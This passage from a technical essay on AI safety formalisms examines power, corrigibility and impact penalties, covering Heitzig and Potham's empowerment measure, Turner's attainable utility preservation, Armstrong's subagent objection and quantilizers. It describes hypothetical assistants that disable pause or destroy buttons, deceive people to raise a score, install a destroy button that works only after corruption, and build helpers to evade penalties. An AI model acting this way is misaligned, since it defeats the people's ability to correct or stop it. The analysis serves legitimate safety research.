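But a formula with a fixed distribution doesn't depend on what the person values, so the system could rewrite their values whenever that made them more powerful. He then multiplied the score by the similarity between the values the person would have under the system's policy and those they would have if it did nothing. Under this rule, the system loses points for teaching someone philosophy, and he saw that it might even undo what the person had learned. This is a specification error, because the system gained nothing by reversing someone's education until he added the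 similarity factor.

One reader objected that the system also could not protect a person from other people's manipulation, because the protection would itself change what the person's values would have been. He agreed, and added that the system might even manipulate the person on the outsiders' behalf. He preferred to compare values over short intervals, which would allow the system to build the person a fortress on request. Another reader suggested that each instruction should carry a limited allowance of influence, so that a request for a philosophy lesson would permit as much influence as a lesson normally has. He imagined a propagandist who pays AI systems to give their users certain values. A system with an allowance could use it on the propagandist's behalf and keep the payment. That fits the argument well, because the trade was profitable before the limit was set and remains profitable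 within it.

### A baseline that rewards disaster

The most serious flaw was in the subtraction. He reported it in November 2025, more than a year after publishing the formula. To see it, suppose that a person's action reveals exactly which values prompted it, and that the system can bring about any outcome. Let *f*(*w*, *u*) be the outcome that the system produces when the person holds values *w* but acts as someone with values *u* would. With *u* and *w* drawn independently from the fixed distribution, the score becomes

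$$S(f) = \mathbb{E}_{u,w}\big[u(f(w,u))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{u,w}\big[u(f(w,w))\big]$$

The first term measures how well the world suits *u* when the action expresses *u*. The second term, the *baseline*, measures how well the world suits *u* when the person holds and expresses some other values. He included the baseline so that the person's power is zero if the outcome never depends on the action, since the two terms are then equal. He expected the system to maximize the score by obeying, because in the second term it cannot know which *u* will be used to judge the outcome.

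A small example shows what he had missed. Suppose there are two equally likely sets of values, A and B. One outcome is worth 1 to A and 0 to B, another is worth 0 to A and 1 to B, and a third is a disaster worth −10 to both. An obedient system always produces the outcome the action specifies. A second system obeys when the action and the held values differ, and causes the disaster when they match. Each cell of the table shows the first term minus the baseline.

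| Judging values *u* | Held values *w* | Obedient system | System that causes disaster on a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| A | B | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| B | A | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| B | B | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.5** | **5.5** |

When *u* and *w* are the same, the disaster appears in both terms and cancels out. When they differ, it appears only in the baseline, so subtracting the loss of 10 produces a gain. Real people usually act on the values they hold, so *u* and *w* nearly always match in the actual world, and the system would cause the disaster. A worse disaster scores higher, and one with a value of −100 would raise the average to 50.5.

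Without the baseline, the disastrous policy would average −4.5 and obedience would average 1. The baseline created the incentive, so this is a specification error, not a system getting around a patch. Four rows of arithmetic are enough to find it. The researcher says that no colleague who read the formula pointed out the problem, but that few of them checked it closely.

The simpler of the two repairs he considered is to delete the baseline, which removes the reward for disaster but causes a problem when a person's action is ambiguous. Suppose an instruction could have come from ten equally likely sets of values, and nine of those would favour the system gathering more resources. The system does best by gathering them, even if this person holds the tenth. It would also have a reason to help the person speak more clearly, but he worried that it would accumulate power in the meantime. This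 is also a specification error. The baseline had prevented it, because pleasing the majority after an uninformative action raised both terms equally, so the system gained nothing.

The other repair keeps the baseline but draws a third set of values *t*, so that action and held values are unrelated in both terms:

$$S_2(f) = \mathbb{E}_{u,w}\big[u(f(w,u))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{u,w,t}\big[u(f(t,w))\big]$$

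In the small case, obedience still scores 0.5 and the disastrous policy falls to 0.25, so the system no longer gains by checking whether actions match values. He objected that the formula had become more complicated, still contained a subtraction, and didn't seem to capture what people mean by power.

The repaired formula still subtracts a baseline, and a system can exploit this. Suppose it can also produce a spiteful version of each favourite outcome, worth 1 to the person who asked for it and −10 to anyone with the other values. If it always delivers the spiteful version, the first term is 1 and the baseline is −4.5, so it scores 1 − (−4.5) = 5.5. It would have scored the same on the original formula. The repair blocks one way of lowering the baseline but leaves another that scores just as high, as the nearest unblocked strategy argument describes. The numbers are only an illustration,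 but he noticed the general possibility in 2024 and wrote that it needed more thought.

He eventually abandoned the formula, keeping it only as a warning. He still thinks corrigibility is a better target than the whole of human values, but has become more pessimistic about reaching it by finding and fixing flaws one at a time.

### From single goals to everyone's power over time

Heitzig and Potham built their measure in four stages, using axioms to narrow the choice of formula at each stage. The first two stages make up the count of attainable goals introduced earlier, which squares each goal's discounted chance of success and gives an individual's power *I* in bits. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a goal the person is certain to reach in ten steps has a discounted chance of about 0.90.

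The third stage combines the power of everyone affected:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Here *h* runs over people, and a higher ξ gives more weight to those with the least power. When ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each give *P* = 2. If one has 6 bits and the other has none, the total is the same but *P* falls to about −0.02. If both start with one bit, still with ξ = 1, no increase in one person's power can make up for taking the other's bit.

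The last stage covers the future. With its parameter for aversion to uncertainty set to 1, the long-term measure is

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, 2^{-\eta P_k}\Big]$$

where *P*ₖ is everyone's combined power *k* steps from now, γ discounts later steps, and η controls how much the assistant should avoid swings in power over time. A moment when people have little power adds a large amount to the sum, and a long period of abundance does not easily make up for it.

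This measure repairs some known defects of empowerment. An assistant that maximizes channel capacity has a reason to offer as many options as possible, even if the person can't cope with them, because channel capacity ignores the person's mistakes. Heitzig and Potham assume that people make more mistakes when they have more options, so the assistant's ideal menu has a definite size. If the person follows a Boltzmann policy, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its score, and the policy's sharpness is 3, the ideal is about 19 options.

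However, the predicted behaviour can depend on small choices in the formula. Both versions of the theory include a person who gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and an assistant that decides how often to ask for confirmation. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the assistant asks twice. In the 2026 version, with the same error rate and discount factor, it asks once, because that version also discounts for the time the successful round takes.

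### Pausing, destroying and misleading

Heitzig and Potham then ask whether their assistant would let people stop it. In their model, a person can attain more goals when the assistant is running than when it is not. The assistant controls whether a pause button and a destroy button work. Each working button gives the person another option, but that option is to stop an assistant that is giving them power.

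The paper concludes that for most settings the assistant leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because a pause reduces the person's power temporarily and destruction reduces it permanently. If the person would almost never press the destroy button and is nearly as capable without help, the assistant leaves both buttons working. It disables even the pause button if it expects people to pause it too often or if its help is too valuable.

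In their example, a person can attain 100 goals while the assistant runs and 90 while it is paused. The pause button stays on if the person would use it on fewer than about one step in 11. Putting other numbers into the same equations gives a limit of about one step in 100 if the person could attain only 50 goals without the assistant, and about one in 800 if they could attain only 10. The assistant therefore takes the button away at a lower rate of use when the person relies more on the assistant.

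The 2025 version was more reassuring about one case, in which a person can achieve 100 goals with the assistant and pauses it on one step in 100. In that version, the assistant disables both buttons if the person could achieve fewer than about 1 goal without help. Under the 2026 equations, the threshold is about 49 goals.

The assistant may also mislead people about each other. In the 2025 paper's example, two people each have a goal and choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each attains their goal with probability 3/4. If only one cooperates, the cooperator's chance is 1/3 and the other person is certain to succeed. If neither cooperates, each has a chance of 1/6. When both people know what the other will do, the stable result is that only one cooperates. The assistant can do better by making each believe the other will refuse. Each then cooperates, because 1/3 is better than 1/6,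 and both end up at 3/4. With the squaring described above and ξ = 1, the deception raises their combined power from about −3.3 bits to −1.8.

Heitzig and Potham reply that such cases arise only when they raise people's total power. The 2026 version adds the important qualification "as measured by L". Here the deception helps the worse-off person a great deal, so some people would accept it. But the assistant gave the other person a false belief that lowers their chance of success from certainty to 3/4. The measure counts beliefs only for their effect on goals, so being deceived does not in itself lower a person's measured power unless their possible goals include not being deceived.

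### The proposed additions and their nearest alternatives

Heitzig and Potham suggest several additions that might reduce these effects. A *regularizer* is an extra term in the score that discourages some behaviour. Neither paper tests the additions on a strong optimizer, so the strategies below come from reasoning about the formulas, not from published results.

One regularizer penalizes the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the assistant's own model predicts. It would penalize the deception in the example, since each person wrongly expects the other to refuse. The nearest remaining option is to lie about something else. The assistant could tell both people that refusing to cooperate with a cooperator succeeds only half the time, when in fact it always succeeds. Each would then prefer to cooperate and correctly expect the other to do the same, so the penalty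 would be zero and both would again end up at 3/4. This works only if the assistant's model allows people to be wrong about consequences, as real people often are. An honest alternative is to arrange a binding agreement that gives both people the same chances, but this takes longer than lying, and the measure discounts delay.

Another suggestion is to make the assistant plan as though it might stop working at any time. This discourages it from making people too dependent on it but does not rule that out. Suppose the assistant uses a discount factor of 0.99 and assumes a 1.1 per cent chance per step of permanent failure. With ξ and η set to 1, a plan that gives the person 64 goals while the assistant works and 8 after it fails scores higher than a plan that gives 12 goals either way. A higher assumed failure rate would reverse this, but a more capable assistant could offer more than 64 goals,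 and some dependent plans would win again.

Another proposal is that the assistant should plan for the possibility that it becomes corrupted and tries to reduce people's power. A marker in the model of the world records whether corruption has occurred, and the power scores change sign if it has. This gives the assistant a reason to help people defend themselves against it, which might include giving them a working destroy button. But the button only needs to work after corruption, so the assistant could install one that does nothing until the marker shows corruption. It would then gain the benefit of the safeguard without letting people stop it in normal operation. The marker is always right in the model, but in practice someone would have to judge whether the assistant was corrupted, and the assistant would gain by making that judgment itself.

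These strategies all fit the nearest unblocked strategy argument, since each was available before the addition and each gives up little or nothing.

Heitzig and Potham worry that someone could distort the measure through the list of possible goals, for example by dividing some goals into many variants. They therefore suggest an alternative that replaces the list by counting every possible continuation of events as a goal. This protects against such manipulation, but it leads to a specification error, because it again counts irrelevant detail as power. On the board of useless switches, where a person has eight choices at each of three steps, there are 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 continuations if discounting is ignored. With the helpful assistant there are only 1 + 5 + 9 + 13 = 28.

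### Measuring how far people can change an AI's policy

The alignment researcher Alex Turner applied the idea behind empowerment directly to correction. In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021), he measured how much a person's present policy can determine an AI system's later policy, where a *policy* is a rule that says what to do in each situation:

$$\max_{p(\pi_H)} I(\pi_H;\, \pi_{AI}^{\,n})$$

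Here π_H is the person's policy now, and the other term is the AI system's policy at a later time *n*. The formula has the same form as empowerment, with policies in place of actions and states. A robot that jumps left whenever a person does scores nothing for this, because its policy stays the same. A system that disables the person before they can reprogram it scores zero.

Turner himself lists several flaws in the measure. A system can score well by letting people change its behaviour in trivial ways, or by steering them to change only what it would do in situations that never arise. He thinks the second problem disappears if people have enough ways to alter the policy. A system can also score well by installing the opposite of whatever the person asks for, since the person's choice still determines the result. The measure ignores any harm involved in a correction, so a system that kills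 the person just before carrying out their requested change still counts as correctable. He concludes that the measure captures only part of corrigibility and is "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against".

These are specification errors, because the bad options score well on Turner's original formula, before any patch. Readers found more. One described a system that obeys anyone who first enters its torture chamber, which counts as highly correctable even though nobody would ever use the option. Another supposed there are 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. Full control over which bad policy the system follows would then score about 166 bits, compared with about 100 for full control over which good one it follows. That reader suggested giving more weight to the changes people care about, which would require some model of what they want.

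A commenter raised the nearest unblocked strategy argument about manipulation in response to a toy example of Turner's. In the example, a person and an AI system choose the colour of a room, and the rules of the game specify which of the system's moves override the person. The commenter pointed out that outside a toy problem, designers would have to define manipulation themselves, and the system could freely use any form they left out. Turner replied that he was offering a measurement, not a solution.

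## Penalizing the assistant's own gain in power

Designers who keep discovering new bad strategies may stop listing them and instead penalize the gain in power that most of them give the assistant. Researchers call formulas that limit an agent's effects in this general way *impact measures*. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed the measure that bears most directly on power, *attainable utility preservation*. It is meant for any AI agent whose designers might have written its task badly. Such an agent should leave the designers able to correct it, and shouldn't wreck things that the correct task would have needed.

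### Attainable utility preservation

Besides its task, the agent has a set of auxiliary goals, which it never has to pursue. It estimates how well it could do on each of them. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the total reward, discounted for delay, that the agent could collect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and from then on pursued only that goal. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty is

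$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

and the agent maximizes

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where *R* is the reward for the task. The division turns the change into a share of what the agent could achieve after doing nothing, so the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter.

In the workshop example, tidying gives the user 3 bits and seizing the neighbour's workshop gives her 6. Suppose that after doing nothing, the assistant could earn 5 points on an auxiliary goal of building a chair, 3 on repairing a car and 2 on printing a leaflet. Tidying raises the chair figure to 5.5, a penalty of 0.5/10, or 0.05. Seizure raises the three figures to 9, 8 and 3, a penalty of 10/10, or 1. With λ = 4, tidying scores 2.8 and seizure scores 2, so the assistant tidies without the designers having to mention the neighbour.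 Tricking the neighbour into lending the workshop would incur the same penalty as seizing it, because the assistant would gain the use of the same tools.

Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in five small grid games, each of which let the agent do something harmful: push a crate into a corner for good, bump into a person, disable its off switch, rescue a vase and then put it back in danger, or stop a pallet from reaching someone. An agent with no penalty did the first three. With the penalty, an agent that planned nine steps ahead did none of the five. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five could be enough, because a stuck crate affects most goals that involve it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports similar behaviour in more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die by simple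 rules.

### What to compare the agent's actions with

The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested it in a model of a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. The agent had to reach a certain square, and taking the dish off the belt didn't get it there any faster. Under two of the three penalties they tried with this baseline, the agent took the dish anyway, because once the customer has eaten it, no state that contains it can be reached again. Without a penalty, the agent mostly left the dish alone, so the penalty had created the incentive to take it, which makes this a specification error.

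The next baseline was the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another game, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that was carrying it to its destruction. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so an intact vase counted as a deviation, and the agent lost points for it at every later step. The agent therefore collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behavior researchers call *offsetting*.

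Turner and colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing for that step only. The agent is then penalized for the rescue once, when it happens, and gains nothing by reversing it.

This let delayed effects through. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. The same problem arose with the off switch in Turner and colleagues' game, where the agent has two steps to disable the switch before it shuts down. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 point per step, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, and doing nothing now and disabling it at the next step is worth 249. The unscaled penalty for disabling it now is therefore 1 point, although a comparison with shutting down would make it 250.

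The repair was to compare the futures that would follow if the agent did nothing for many steps after each option. This catches both the falling vase and the disabled switch. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives an example of the harm it still permits. A self-driving car speeds up on a road where a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The formula penalizes the car for the predicted collision as soon as it speeds up, whether or not it brakes later. From then on, driving through the light is the default, so it adds no further penalty, while braking probably does.

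She suggested returning to the world in which the agent never acted as the baseline, and using the task reward to prevent offsetting. An agent that earns a point for every step on which the vase is intact has a reason not to put it back. A reward that adds up people's power over time, like Heitzig and Potham's, already has this form. But the penalty would also recur at every step, so the assistant would undo its help whenever the continuing penalty exceeded the continuing gain.

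All of these versions depend on what happens when the agent does nothing. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if someone's business would collapse without her assistant, the assistant gets no penalty for damage that the collapse would have caused anyway.

### Counting losses, gains or both

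Designers also have to decide how to measure the difference from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues first measured it by how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. Under this measure, any irreversible action gets the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. In a game where the agent had to move a box, it could push the box aside or take a shorter route that jammed the box in a corner. Neither move was exactly reversible, so both got the maximum penalty and the agent took the shorter route.

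Their replacement, *relative reachability*, averages the loss of access over all states:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\mathcal{R}(s'_t; s) - \mathcal{R}(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here *s*ₜ is the current state, *s′*ₜ is the baseline state, and 𝓡(*x*; *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (already there). Jamming the box cuts off more states than moving it aside, so the agent moves it aside. The exact version compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds.

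Relative reachability penalizes only losses in the states an agent can reach. A running agent can reach more states than one that has shut down, so it receives no penalty for disabling its off switch. Both research groups found that agents with loss-only penalties disabled the switch in some set-ups. Attainable utility preservation discourages this by counting changes in both directions, but it also penalizes an assistant for reducing its own power. If an assistant installs a new off switch that its user will sometimes press, its attainable scores fall, and it receives the same penalty as for a gain of equal size.

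Designers could instead measure the assistant's own empowerment, as channel capacity, and penalize any change in it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty on reductions in empowerment would miss an agent that replaced sushi with a vase, since the number of states it could reach might stay the same. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions.

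### Armstrong's subagent objection

In early 2020 the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent can evade these penalties by building a helper, or *subagent*, whose power the formula does not count. His simplest example, in *Appendix*, is a robot at one end of a very long corridor. It earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor hold teleporters, and a robot that touches one can go anywhere from then on. To discourage the robot from touching them, the designers choose a single auxiliary goal, pressing a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. Moving closer to a teleporter makes the robot better able to achieve that goal, which brings a penalty. With a large enough λ, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter, and never touches one.

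Now suppose spare parts are within reach. The robot stays two moves from a teleporter while it builds a helper beside it. Its best way to reach the red button is still to go there itself, so its attainable score does not change and it receives no penalty. Once the helper is finished, the robot does nothing for the rest of the game, which the step-by-step baseline never penalizes. The helper goes to a teleporter, jumps to the blue button and earns the reward. This plan is faster than walking if the corridor is long enough.

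Armstrong then gave a general recipe. The robot writes the helper's program before building it, with two rules. If the robot ever starts to pursue an auxiliary goal, the helper dismantles itself. Otherwise, it does whatever serves the robot's main task. To calculate the penalty, the formula asks how well the robot would do on each auxiliary goal if it pursued that goal after building the helper. In every one of those imagined futures the helper dismantles itself, so for each *i*

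$$Q_i(s, \text{build}) = Q_i(s, \varnothing)$$

and the penalty is zero. In reality the robot never pursues an auxiliary goal, and the helper continues without limits.

In the workshop example, the assistant can likewise build a helper that seizes the neighbour's tools for the user but gives them up if the assistant ever tries to build a chair, repair a car or print a leaflet. The assistant's own figures therefore stay at 5, 3 and 2. The plan scores the full 6 bits, against 2.8 for tidying, and raising λ makes no difference because the penalty term it multiplies is zero. This makes seizure through a helper the nearest unblocked strategy.

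An agent can evade the penalty without a helper. In Armstrong's longer account, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot that makes itself unable to turn can walk straight past a forbidden area, because it could no longer use what lies there. Any agent that can restrict its own future actions can lower its attainable scores while keeping the abilities it needs for its task.

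### Which replies hold

Counting the helper's power as the agent's own would require a formula that recognizes helpers. Armstrong asks how it would treat a boulder that the agent has set rolling past the red button, since momentum keeps the boulder off the button just as programming keeps the helper off it. One reader of his longer account thought the loophole exists because the penalty does not distinguish helpers from people. The reader considered dropping the comparison with doing nothing and penalizing a high attainable score instead. The agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals, which is the opposite of what an empowerment assistant is for.

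Returning to the baseline in which the agent never acted works better, because standing still no longer cancels the penalty, so the helper has to keep the robot's attainable scores close to what they would have been. But the helper can still go where the robot could not. In one layout, the robot has to take a long detour to avoid coming near the red button, while a helper whose program rules out pressing it goes straight past. The penalty, meant to limit what the agent *could* do, ends up limiting only what actually happens. This baseline also brings back offsetting.

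Armstrong found that loss-only penalties such as relative reachability still work against the trick under the same baseline. A robot that gives its legs to an independent helper is penalized because it loses access to many states. The finding is correct, but it doesn't help here, because these penalties never limited gains in power.

Turner's own answer was to drop the auxiliary goals and penalize the agent for becoming better able to achieve its main goal. A helper that kept this penalty low would also have to keep the agent from getting better at its task, so there would be little reason to build one. He also changed the scaling and penalized only increases. In the off-switch game, the earlier version without a planning model disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less, and the new one did so only when λ was 0.125 or less.

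Armstrong replied that the robot could avoid the penalty by programming the helper to hold the robot back for one turn if the helper is finished on schedule, but not if it is finished a turn late. The robot then has the same attainable scores whether it continues building or pauses for a turn, so building incurs no penalty. Afterwards, the robot can stand still without penalty. Turner accepted that agents can redefine their attainable scores by restricting themselves. He expected a better design to solve the problem, as had happened with earlier objections, but he had not found one.

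Turner's version has a further problem for an empowerment assistant. The assistant's main goal is to increase people's power, so this version would penalize it for becoming better at helping them.

Armstrong devised these helpers by hand for small worlds, and none came from a trained system. With many auxiliary goals, a helper would have to satisfy many conditions at once. But he points out that a helper needn't bring the penalty to zero, only below that of any other useful plan.

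### A broad penalty compared with a list

The broad penalty covers more than a list does. In the off-switch example, the assistant's first three tricks all keep it running. If the comparison looks far enough ahead, they all raise its attainable scores, so one penalty covers them without naming any. The hidden copy on another machine is harder to cover because it is a helper.

A broad penalty also misses some harms. In a comment on Krakovna's post, Turner says that stopping an agent from seeking power doesn't require information about human values, but preventing unwanted side effects in general does. A broken vase on the other side of the planet doesn't change what the agent can achieve, so it adds nothing to the penalty. An assistant that increased its user's power by taking options away from strangers would also incur no penalty for doing so, unless its own abilities changed too.

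The argument still applies to a broad penalty. A system can evade a list of penalized acts with one act that the list omits, but to evade the broad penalty it has to separate what it can bring about from what the formula counts as its own ability. That probably takes more planning, so the broad penalty may work for longer as systems improve. But a system that finds such a method can use it for every kind of power-seeking at once.

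A 2026 method avoids imagined futures. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with ratings from several overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple checks. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's rating of an action differs from its rating of a cautious default, such as deferring to a person. The weight on the penalty changes during use:

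$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here ℓₜ is 1 after a harmful outcome and 0 after a harmless one, α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α = 0.05, one harmful outcome raises λ by 0.95η and 19 harmless ones bring it back down, so the long-run rate of harm stays at or below one in twenty. On a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent.

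Overseers rate the action itself, so a helper gets no credit for how well it would behave in an imagined future. But if no overseer recognizes what a piece of code will do, the code may get the same ratings as the default, and λ rises only after someone detects the harm. A limit on the average rate also gives little protection against a harm that needs to happen only once. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes experiments in which heavier penalties and general regularizers narrowed or slowed language models' search for loopholes without changing what the models were optimizing.

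### The cost in help

Strong penalties can stop an agent from working at all. In Turner and colleagues' games, reaching the goal ended the game and with it every chance to pursue an auxiliary goal, so the agent lost its entire attainable score on that auxiliary goal. Its net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, where λ is the weight on the penalty, so with λ above 1 it never finished. Turner suggests starting with a large λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is safe if catastrophic plans are penalized far more heavily than useful ones, and he mentions a factor of ten.

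An empowerment assistant makes that gap harder to achieve, because helping people often requires money, access and tools. Suppose the workshop's owner offers the assistant her keys and a budget so it can fetch and operate tools for her. This gives her 5 bits. It also raises the assistant's figures on its three goals from 5, 3 and 2 to 8, 6 and 4, which is a penalty of 0.8 before scaling by λ. Bold type marks the highest score for each λ.

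| What the assistant does | User's power in bits | Penalty before λ | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidies her workshop | 3 | 0.05 | 2.9 | **2.8** | **2.7** |
| Accepts her keys and budget | 5 | 0.80 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Seizes the neighbour's workshop | 6 | 1.00 | **4.0** | 2.0 | 0.0 |

No value of λ makes the assistant accept the keys. Accepting them scores higher than seizure only when λ is above 5, and higher than tidying only when λ is below about 2.7. If seizure carried a penalty of 3 instead of 1, any λ between about 0.5 and 2.7 would work. The problem arises when the help people want gives the assistant nearly as much ability as the act they fear, and the formula treats power that someone offered the same as power that the assistant took.

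The penalty does usefully lead the assistant to prefer giving someone a tool she operates herself over providing a service she can get only by asking, because the tool adds to her power but adds little to the assistant's. This favours Anna's kind of power over Ben's. The penalty also works against the tendency of Heitzig and Potham's assistant to keep itself running when its help is valuable.

Designers could exempt any power that a person hands over willingly. The assistant could then accept the keys without penalty, but it would also gain by persuading the owner to hand over her bank account.

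## Mild optimization as a reply

The nearest unblocked strategy argument depends on a strong optimizer, so one reply is to build assistants that use *mild optimization*, which means choosing options that score well without pushing the score to its maximum. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of a system asked to paint one car pink. It paints the car and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

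The reply has some force because ordinary ways of helping usually outnumber harmful ones, so an assistant that chooses loosely among good options will mostly pick an ordinary one, though how often depends on how it chooses.

### Choosing at random, weighted by score

The assistant that Heitzig and Potham describe follows a Boltzmann policy. If *Q*(*a*) is the long-term human power, in bits, that it expects after action *a*, it picks that action with probability

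$$\pi(a) = \frac{2^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b 2^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

Each extra bit multiplies an action's relative chance by 2^β. When β is zero, the assistant picks at random, and as β grows without limit, it becomes a maximizer. Only the differences between scores matter, so a delay, which takes the same number of bits off every score, leaves the probabilities unchanged. The assistant therefore has as much reason to avoid disempowering people in the distant future as in the near future.

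Heitzig and Potham keep β finite because their measure will almost certainly miss some subtle aspect of power, and full maximization might push that aspect to a terrible level. The assistant's model of the world may also be wrong, so an action may only seem to empower people. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* adds that some randomness lets the assistant explore and improve its model. But if β is too low, the assistant will often take actions that disempower people even by their measure.

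Suppose the assistant has 1,000 ordinary helpful actions worth 3 bits each, plus the three tricks that kept it running in the off-switch example, each worth about 6 bits and none penalized. At β = 1, each ordinary action has a weight of 8, and the tricks have weights of 64, 60 and 56. The ordinary actions therefore have 8,000 of the total weight of 8,180, or 97.8 per cent.

| β | Ordinary help | One of the three tricks | At least one trick in 100 independent decisions |
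|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 56% |
| 1 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 89% |
| 2 | 85.5% | 14.5% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 9.4% | 90.6% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 98.7% | over 99.9% |

Above about β = 2.9, the tricks' greater appeal outweighs their rarity. In their 2025 test, a small grid world with a locked door, Heitzig and Potham raised β gradually from 1 to 5 during training. A β of 5 was harmless there, but it would give almost no protection on this list.

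Lowering β also makes blunders more likely. Suppose the list also includes 100 blunders that each leave the user with a single outcome (0 bits), such as deleting her files. At β = 0.5, the assistant commits a blunder 3.4 per cent of the time and uses a trick 0.8 per cent of the time. At β = 2, the figures are 0.1 and 14.5 per cent. No value of β brings the combined chance of a blunder or a trick below about 3.3 per cent.

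A given β also does not guarantee any particular level of safety, because the probabilities depend on how high the scores go and how many options there are. If one option worth 20 bits were added to the original list, the assistant would choose it 99 per cent of the time even at β = 1. If instead each trick came in a hundred variants, the assistant would choose some variant of a trick 69 per cent of the time at β = 1. A more capable assistant would probably find more variants and higher-scoring options, so a β that was safe for one version may not be safe for the next.

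### Quantilizers

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, a method whose guarantee doesn't depend on how high the scores go. It starts from a *base distribution*, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a careful person, would take each action. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the probability, and picks at random from what remains, in proportion to the base probabilities. With *q* = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions the trusted source might take.

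Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the proof of Taylor's guarantee. Let *D*(*a*) be the base probability of an action. The quantilizer gives each action either zero probability or at most *D*(*a*)/*q*, because it has spread the whole probability over a fraction *q* of the original. If *c*(*a*) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

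$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}$$

A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth therefore does at most ten times as much expected harm as the base distribution, and one that picks from the top hundredth at most a hundred times as much. The designers don't need to know what the harm is, and the bound doesn't depend on the score. A trick worth 600 bits is no more likely to be picked than one worth 6. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2015), explains that Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with this kind of limit on harm.

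The Arbital entry gives an intuitive reason for this. Suppose an adversary could make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, but could make the status quo only somewhat worse on average. The adversary would ruin outcomes that are very unlikely in the status quo, because doing so barely lowers the status quo's average value. The best defence is to spread the choice over many good outcomes instead of aiming at one.

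If the base distribution gives all 1,003 actions on the off-switch list equal probability, the chance of drawing one of the three tricks is 0.3 per cent. With *q* = 0.1, all three tricks fall in the top tenth, and the quantilizer picks one about 3 per cent of the time, which is exactly the limit. With *q* = 0.01, it picks one about 30 per cent of the time.

The proof fails if an action can have hidden benefits that offset its harm. Suppose the base distribution takes actions A and B equally often, where A does 10 units of harm and B does 10 units of good that are not counted in the score. The average harm is zero, so the formula would limit the quantilizer's expected harm to zero. But if A has the higher score, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 always takes A and does 10 units of harm. Carey shows that a weaker guarantee holds when the hidden benefits have a known upper limit. When hidden benefits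 and harms are both unlimited, only copying the base distribution has a guarantee. This is a serious restriction for an empowerment assistant, since human helpers often benefit people in ways that no measure of power includes.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games, each with a flawed score, using recorded human play as the base distribution. A maximizer exploited the flaw in every game. In a walking task that rewarded leaning forward, it leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one, and only with *q* = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey notes that the trained quantilizers only approximated the ideal one and learned from samples of the base distribution.

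### Penalties for straying from a trusted policy

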